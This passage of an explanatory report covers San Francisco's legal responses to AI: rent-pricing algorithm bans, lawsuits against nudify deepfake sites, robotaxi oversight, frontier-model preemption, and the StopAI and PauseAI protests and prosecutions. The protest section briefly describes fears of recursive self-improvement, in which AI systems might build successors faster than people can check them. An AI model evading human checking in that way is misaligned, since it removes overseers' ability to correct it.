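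No court has decided whether such bans are constitutional. RealPage sued Berkeley over a similar ordinance in April 2025, arguing that the ordinance violated its right to free speech (Kearns, 2025). At the time, the company said it was considering legal action against other cities, including San Francisco (MarketBeat, 2025). It dropped the Berkeley case in January 2026 and cannot bring the same claims again. Morgan Lewis still expects landlords to question whether cities have the authority to pass these laws and whether the penalties are excessive.

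By then the federal government had forced larger changes. A settlement that a judge approved in May 2026 generally bars RealPage from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage can train models on such data only if the data is at least a year old and does not come from active leases. San Francisco's definition has no exception for old data, so a product that complies with the federal settlement could still be illegal in the city. Renters have separately won class settlements worth nearly $360 million from RealPage and large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

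California's legislature also amended the state's antitrust law, from January 2026, to cover shared pricing algorithms in every industry. A bill on rental software, the California Legislature's *Housing rental terms* (2025), stalled in committee. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) notes that the amended law goes further than San Francisco's by including public data, and that it carries civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, it applies only if the companies conspired or someone coerced a business into adopting a recommended price. Under the city's ordinance, a tenant needs to show only that the landlord used a banned tool.

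### Websites that make fake nudes

San Francisco's City Attorney can sometimes sue companies far outside the city, even without a local ordinance. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the City Attorney can enforce, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law, so prosecutors can use the statute to enforce laws on many subjects. The defendant does not need an office in California if it does enough business with people there. In 2020 the California Supreme Court confirmed that a county district attorney could seek penalties for violations across the state, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a city attorney.

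David Chiu used this law in August 2024 against "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. Two of his senior lawyers, both mothers of teenage daughters, had read about girls victimized by such images and asked to investigate. The city sued the operators of 16 sites, which it said had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of the year. It alleged they had broken state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, image-based abuse and child pornography.

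Victims could rarely bring such a case themselves. Chiu's chief deputy, Yvonne Meré, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that the images carry no mark showing which site made them. The city could sue over the business without tracing individual images.

The city still had to find the owners. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) lists as defendants five companies, one man and 50 others whom the city could not yet identify. The operators were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024). Investigators traced some of them through companies that had handled their payments or helped people find the sites, Chiu said in ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. The city added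 the newly identified owners to the case in March 2025.

The first judgment came two months later. Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the websites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating similar sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The ban also covers its owners, which makes it harder for them to start again under another company name.

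By February 2026 the case covered 22 sites. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and was still trying to serve another. Two defendants had settled, and he expected a court to rule against at least three more by default because they had not responded. Eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California".

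A site that blocks Californian visitors can keep operating elsewhere, and someone in San Francisco can often get around the block with software that hides their location. A default judgment alone also has little effect on an operator with no money or staff in the United States, because foreign courts are often unwilling to collect another government's penalties. The lawsuit has been most useful for getting other companies to act. Some of the businesses that register web addresses cooperated with the city, and an operator in Estonia needs their services wherever it keeps its money.

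Chiu has since put more pressure on such intermediaries. A state law he supported, in force since January 2026, makes it easier to sue companies that knowingly keep providing services to deepfake pornography sites. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reported that in July he sent the two companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores. Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). A cease-and-desist letter is a threat to sue, so the companies could refuse and let a court decide, though both have far more to lose in California than an anonymous operator abroad.

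Legal experts warned in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) that the city's litigation could lead to broader First Amendment challenges. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban sexual images of nonexistent children merely because the images looked real. Nudify sites have a weaker claim to protection because they use pictures of real people, who suffer when the images spread. Settlements and default judgments have left the First Amendment question largely untested.

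### Robotaxis

San Francisco has much less authority over driverless taxis. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company can test and operate driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it can carry passengers and charge fares. A city cannot refuse a licence, limit the number of cars or set its own safety standard.

By the summer of 2023 two companies were running driverless cars in San Francisco: Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. City transport officials asked the California Public Utilities Commission to expand service gradually and require more data. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained that the cars were getting in the way of her crews. On 10 August the commission voted 3–1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at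 any hour. One commissioner in the majority had been a lawyer for Cruise.

Chiu asked the commission to suspend the decision while the city challenged it, but the service continued. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was heading to an emergency, and the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet. In December the city asked a state appeals court to review Waymo's permit, but Waymo's service also continued.

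Cruise lost its permits because of a crash on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials video only up to the initial stop. Cruise said it had played the full video.

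City officials had warned about Cruise for months, but the state, not the city, stopped its service. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and its chief executive resigned. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo opened its San Francisco service to the general public in June 2024. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week across six US metropolitan areas and had begun carrying passengers to and from San Francisco International Airport. The city has real control at the airport because it owns the property. The airport made Waymo wait years for access, then issued a permit that required the company to test in stages before serving the public.

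The city also has some control through its streets and taxes. It removed private cars from much of Market Street in 2020, and Mayor Daniel Lurie let Waymo back onto it in 2025. Parking officers gave Waymo's cars 589 tickets in 2024. Voters approved a ride-hailing tax in 2019 that covers driverless rides, but the city needed the state legislature's permission to introduce it. Officials can ask Waymo for data on stalled cars, but they usually depend on the state to require the company to provide it.

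Moving violations were harder to penalize because there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, state law has let police send the company a notice of violation, which it must pass on to the DMV. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. A bill that would have given cities more power over driverless cars failed in the legislature in 2024. After a Waymo car killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in October 2025, Supervisor Jackie Fielder proposed asking the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow the service.

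The city and Waymo have used different evidence about safety. By the August 2023 vote, the fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Cars had stopped in front of fire engines, driven into emergency scenes and blocked fire stations. The incidents involved both companies' cars, and most did not involve a crash.

Waymo's researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's later updates, based on more than twice the distance, gave similar results.

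The fire department's count cannot show whether robotaxis obstruct crews more often than human drivers do, because it has no comparable figure for ordinary cars and depends on firefighters writing reports. Waymo's study compares rates, but it leaves out cases where a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. The company also chose the methods, though it published them along with much of the data. Its evidence that the cars injure fewer people is strong. The evidence on deaths is weaker because they are rare, with American drivers causing roughly one for every 80 million miles.

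Neither measure covers the risk of a whole fleet failing at once, and a company with an excellent crash record can still leave a city with blocked streets in an emergency. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this, and the number of requests had caused delays.

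### Frontier models

No San Francisco ordinance governs how a company trains a frontier model or when it can release one. The AI measures that supervisors took up in 2025 and 2026 were mainly about rents, robotaxis and the city's own technology.

Senate Bill 53, which California adopted in September 2025, overrides any local law adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The bill, written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing those risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

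There is a good case for leaving AI safety rules to the state. A model released in San Francisco is available everywhere, and different rules in each city would be costly to follow without protecting anyone much better. A city also has few staff who could judge whether a frontier model is safe. But Senate Bill 53 mainly requires disclosure, and it stops San Francisco from adding a stricter rule if supervisors think the state's is too weak.

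Even without that law, the city would struggle to control how AI models are trained. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their training in data centres elsewhere, so San Francisco's building permits and zoning rules apply to their offices but not to those data centres. The city can tax the companies' sales, but this gives it no authority over model releases.

The city could set conditions on what it buys. In 1997 San Francisco began requiring its contractors to offer employees' domestic partners the same benefits as spouses, and many companies changed their policies. Federal courts upheld the rule for ordinary purchases but limited it at the airport, where airlines had no alternative. The city could refuse to buy from an AI lab that did not allow outside safety tests, but its chatbot licences are worth very little to such large companies.

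The Unfair Competition Law probably gives the city its best chance of influencing a frontier model. If a lab misled Californians about how safe a product was, or sold one that broke state law, Chiu could sue and ask a court to order changes. He would not need a new ordinance or the Board's permission. But such a case would normally come after the model's release, and he would have to prove that the company had deceived people or otherwise broken the law, not just that the model was dangerous.

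## Protests against the AI labs and the court cases that followed

Protesters against San Francisco's AI labs mainly fear that the companies will build systems nobody can control. Since 2024, protesters have marched to the labs' offices, gone on hunger strike outside one of them and chained another's doors shut. City officials cannot grant the protesters' demands, but they control the police who clear the doorways. The elected District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, decides which protesters to prosecute under state law.

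### What the protesters fear and demand

Sam Kirchner, who co-founded the protest group StopAI in 2024, told KQED that nobody could prove a system smarter than people would stay safe forever. He compared the danger to how humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Few technologies can be proven permanently safe, so his argument also depends on the claim that people would get no chance to correct a mistake.

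StopAI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. In December 2024, he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in the group, said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. People who think they have only a year or two, rather than decades, may feel that they should at least block a door instead of lobbying Congress and waiting for elections.

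By late 2026 protesters were also calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI explained the worry in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Once a model matches a lab's best engineers at AI development, the lab can run a million copies of it day and night. Those copies build a better model, which builds an even better one, possibly faster than people can check the results.

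Many protesters have more immediate complaints too. Kaufmyn has blamed AI for surveillance, job losses, suicides and deaths in Gaza, and others object to the water that data centres use. The main campaigns also want different things:

| Campaign | Demand | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A halt to frontier AI development | Lawful protest and lobbying |
| StopAI | A permanent global ban on superintelligence | Rallies, blockades and other nonviolent law-breaking |
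| Irreplaceable | A freeze while Congress and the public set rules | Rallies and walkouts |

OpenAI says it is developing its systems to benefit all of humanity. It did not answer KQED's questions about the protests. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic has written that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

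Anthropic usually justifies building such systems anyway by arguing that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so careful developers should lead. The obvious objection is that every lab can make the same argument.

### How PauseAI and StopAI parted

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). He took the name from an open letter calling for a pause, which the Future of Life Institute had published two months earlier. That nonprofit is now PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Holly Elmore runs from Berkeley, holds demonstrations and lobbies Congress.

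PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law or obstruct the companies, and it counts damage to property as violence. StopAI's founders, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI but wanted to go further. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Reichstadter already had a long history of civil disobedience. In 2022 he had chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

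StopAI's founders thought PauseAI's approach was too polite for an emergency. They drew on the political scientist Gene Sharp's catalogue of nonviolent methods, which includes sit-ins and seeking imprisonment. An arrest could help the campaign because a trial would give the defendants a public platform. Elmore wants change through ordinary democratic means, and her organisation vets volunteers and controls its messages closely to keep out extreme views.

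A group that depends on lobbying has good reason to avoid breaking the law, since legislators may refuse to meet people they associate with blockades. StopAI, which was mostly a handful of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland, had less to lose.

### The blockade of OpenAI

StopAI had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, Reichstadter locked the front doors of the company's Mission Bay headquarters with a steel chain. He told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. Then he, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the doors.

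OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, so police cited them and cut the chain.

OpenAI's offices were closed that day, so the blockade probably kept few employees from working. Kaufmyn, Kirchner and Reichstadter nevertheless admitted interfering with the company's business. They told KQED they were fighting the misdemeanour charges in court to draw attention to their cause.

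In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man climbed up and held out a subpoena, as Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* describes. The man was an investigator from the Public Defender's Office, the city agency that represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. The office said it had already tried to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. It wanted him to appear in court as a witness, while another part of the city government was prosecuting people for blocking OpenAI's door.

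Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. At a hearing on 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

Reichstadter returned to OpenAI on 4 December, apparently in breach of a court order to stay away. Police arrested him, and he was in jail without bail the next day. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) had given the trial date as 5 December, but the court moved it to 29 January, and Kaufmyn's trial opened later in 2026.

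### Kaufmyn's trial and sentence

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Under California's standard jury instructions, Kaufmyn would have had to show that:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else
- she had no adequate legal alternative
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided
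- she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed so too
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency

Altman's testimony could have helped with the first of these. He has described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us", and Kaufmyn cited that remark as one of her reasons for joining the blockade. She hoped her lawyer would issue the subpoena again if the judge allowed the defence.

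Arguing that she had no legal alternative was much harder, because police had offered her a place to protest a few feet away. She could reply that years of lawful campaigning had not slowed the labs, but she would still have needed to explain how chaining the door of a closed office could prevent human extinction.

American courts have usually rejected the necessity defence in political protest cases for similar reasons. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that people can never use it when they break an unrelated law, such as one against trespassing, to oppose a government policy. That ruling does not bind California's state courts, and StopAI was opposing a company, so the ruling did not by itself defeat Kaufmyn's argument.

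*הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reported that her fear did not convince the jury that she was justified in breaking the law. That suggests the jurors heard the argument in some form. The judge may still have barred them from acquitting her on the grounds of necessity, since defendants can sometimes describe their motives even when a judge has ruled out that defence.

The jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Announcing the verdict on 9 June 2026, Jenkins said it rejected the idea that protesters could "endanger public safety as a means to an end". In describing the evidence, her office mentioned no injury or threat to anyone.

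Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days, but the court sentenced her to 14 days. She entered San Francisco County Jail on 14 August, according to International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), and expected to serve seven days. ynet attributes the reduction to California's rules for calculating jail time, while Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) attributes it to time she had already served.

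A human rights group criticised the sentence. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, called on the authorities to protect peaceful protest and avoid disproportionate punishment. One can reasonably argue that jail was too harsh for a nonviolent blockade of a closed office. The complaint about free expression is weaker, because Kaufmyn could have kept protesting from the pavement without committing any of the four offences.

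News outlets reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. She was apparently the first to serve a sentence for it. Reichstadter had been in jail eight months earlier, but he was awaiting trial and seems not to have served a sentence by August 2026. Kirchner had disappeared before the trial, and a warrant for his arrest was outstanding.

StopAI had hoped the trial would make ordinary people consider the threat of extinction from AI. Only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, attended the group's press conference on the trial's opening day. Kaufmyn's jailing received more coverage. News outlets in Britain and the Middle East reported it, and Democracy Now! interviewed her from jail.

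### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He demanded that Amodei meet him, acknowledge the existential risks of AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, when he said his body "was beginning to shut down".

Amodei had arguably met one of those demands two years earlier by signing the statement on extinction. He and Reichstadter agreed that AI could be catastrophic, but Reichstadter thought this obliged Anthropic to stop, while Amodei thought the company should continue carefully.

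Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a parallel hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They asked the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. A lab could accept this more easily than Reichstadter's demand, because it would not have to stop while its rivals continued. Trazzi and Sheremet ended their strikes before Reichstadter did, without getting the promise.

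### The protests of 2026

StopAI took part in a local "Stop the AI Race" protest in March 2026. On 11 July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*).

In August, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions launched Irreplaceable, a campaign that organised walkouts and rallies in 50 US cities on 20 October. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI that day. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes signs about the political power of technology companies and the water used by data centres.

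More than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the company's first day of trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Some lined up against the front door, according to Malen's *Photos* (2026), and police arrested about four people. Others protested in New York the same day. Anthropic's public offering was the largest on record.

There is no steady trend in these numbers. The July march was on a Saturday, when more people are free, while the October and November protests were on working days. Even the largest crowd was small for a city of San Francisco's size. But the unions and civil rights groups that joined could matter more than turnout at any one protest, since they have members and political connections that StopAI lacks.

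Some critics have worked at the labs. Jacob Coxon, who joined the November protest, had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic two months earlier and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI as a researcher for nearly four years. In October 2024, after leaving, he argued publicly that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work without permission. OpenAI maintained that its use of the material was legal. Balaji died in San Francisco that November, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play. His parents dispute the suicide ruling. They commissioned a private autopsy and sued the city to obtain records.

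### Threats and violence

StopAI's most serious crisis began in November 2025 with an argument about the wording of its messages. Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, alleged that Kirchner demanded access to its money that evening and punched him when he refused. According to Hall, Kirchner also said he had lost faith in nonviolence. StopAI expelled Kirchner. When he missed the hearing on 21 November, members found his apartment unlocked and empty, and they warned the police and several AI companies that he might be dangerous.

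Callers told police that day that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people", Goldman reported. OpenAI told employees to shelter in place, but no attack followed. Judge Evangelista issued a warrant for Kirchner because he did not appear in court. He was still missing in April 2026. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, nobody in StopAI had seen him since he disappeared, and she used her press conference to ask him to get in touch. No court has tested the allegations.

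On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's San Francisco home. The authorities accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, of the attack. They also alleged that he went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Nobody was hurt. PauseAI and StopAI answered questions about him that month, when the case had not yet reached trial.

Both groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including one in December 2025 that said it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none of his messages explicitly called for violence. StopAI said he had joined its public forum months before the attack and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

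StopAI also said in April that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. But Reichstadter spoke at the group's press conference when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with it. Whether he still belongs to the group matters less in his case, because he has consistently called for nonviolent action, but the discrepancy makes StopAI's account of its membership harder to rely on.

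Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI panic, thinks the movement bears some responsibility. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. She pointed to the lockdown at OpenAI as an earlier warning.

Her explanation is plausible. Someone who believes that a few companies will kill everyone within a year or two could come to see violence as self-defence, and Kirchner's friends have described the strain that his fear of extinction put on him. But two alleged cases cannot show how often this happens, or whether either man would have been violent without the movement. Protesters are also not the only people who talk about extinction, since Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement about it.

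Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against treating campaigners for regulation as violent extremists. He compared them to the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence in the nineteenth century after others had ignored their concerns about machinery. In his view, dismissing critics of AI could similarly feed resentment.

Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five leaders in April 2026, argued that nonviolent protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence. That may well be true for some of them, and the group did report one of its own founders to the police. StopAI could reduce the risk of violence further by being more careful about deadlines. A prediction of extinction within one to three years goes well beyond the Hinton estimate its members like to cite, and it leaves frightened people very little time to try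 anything peaceful.
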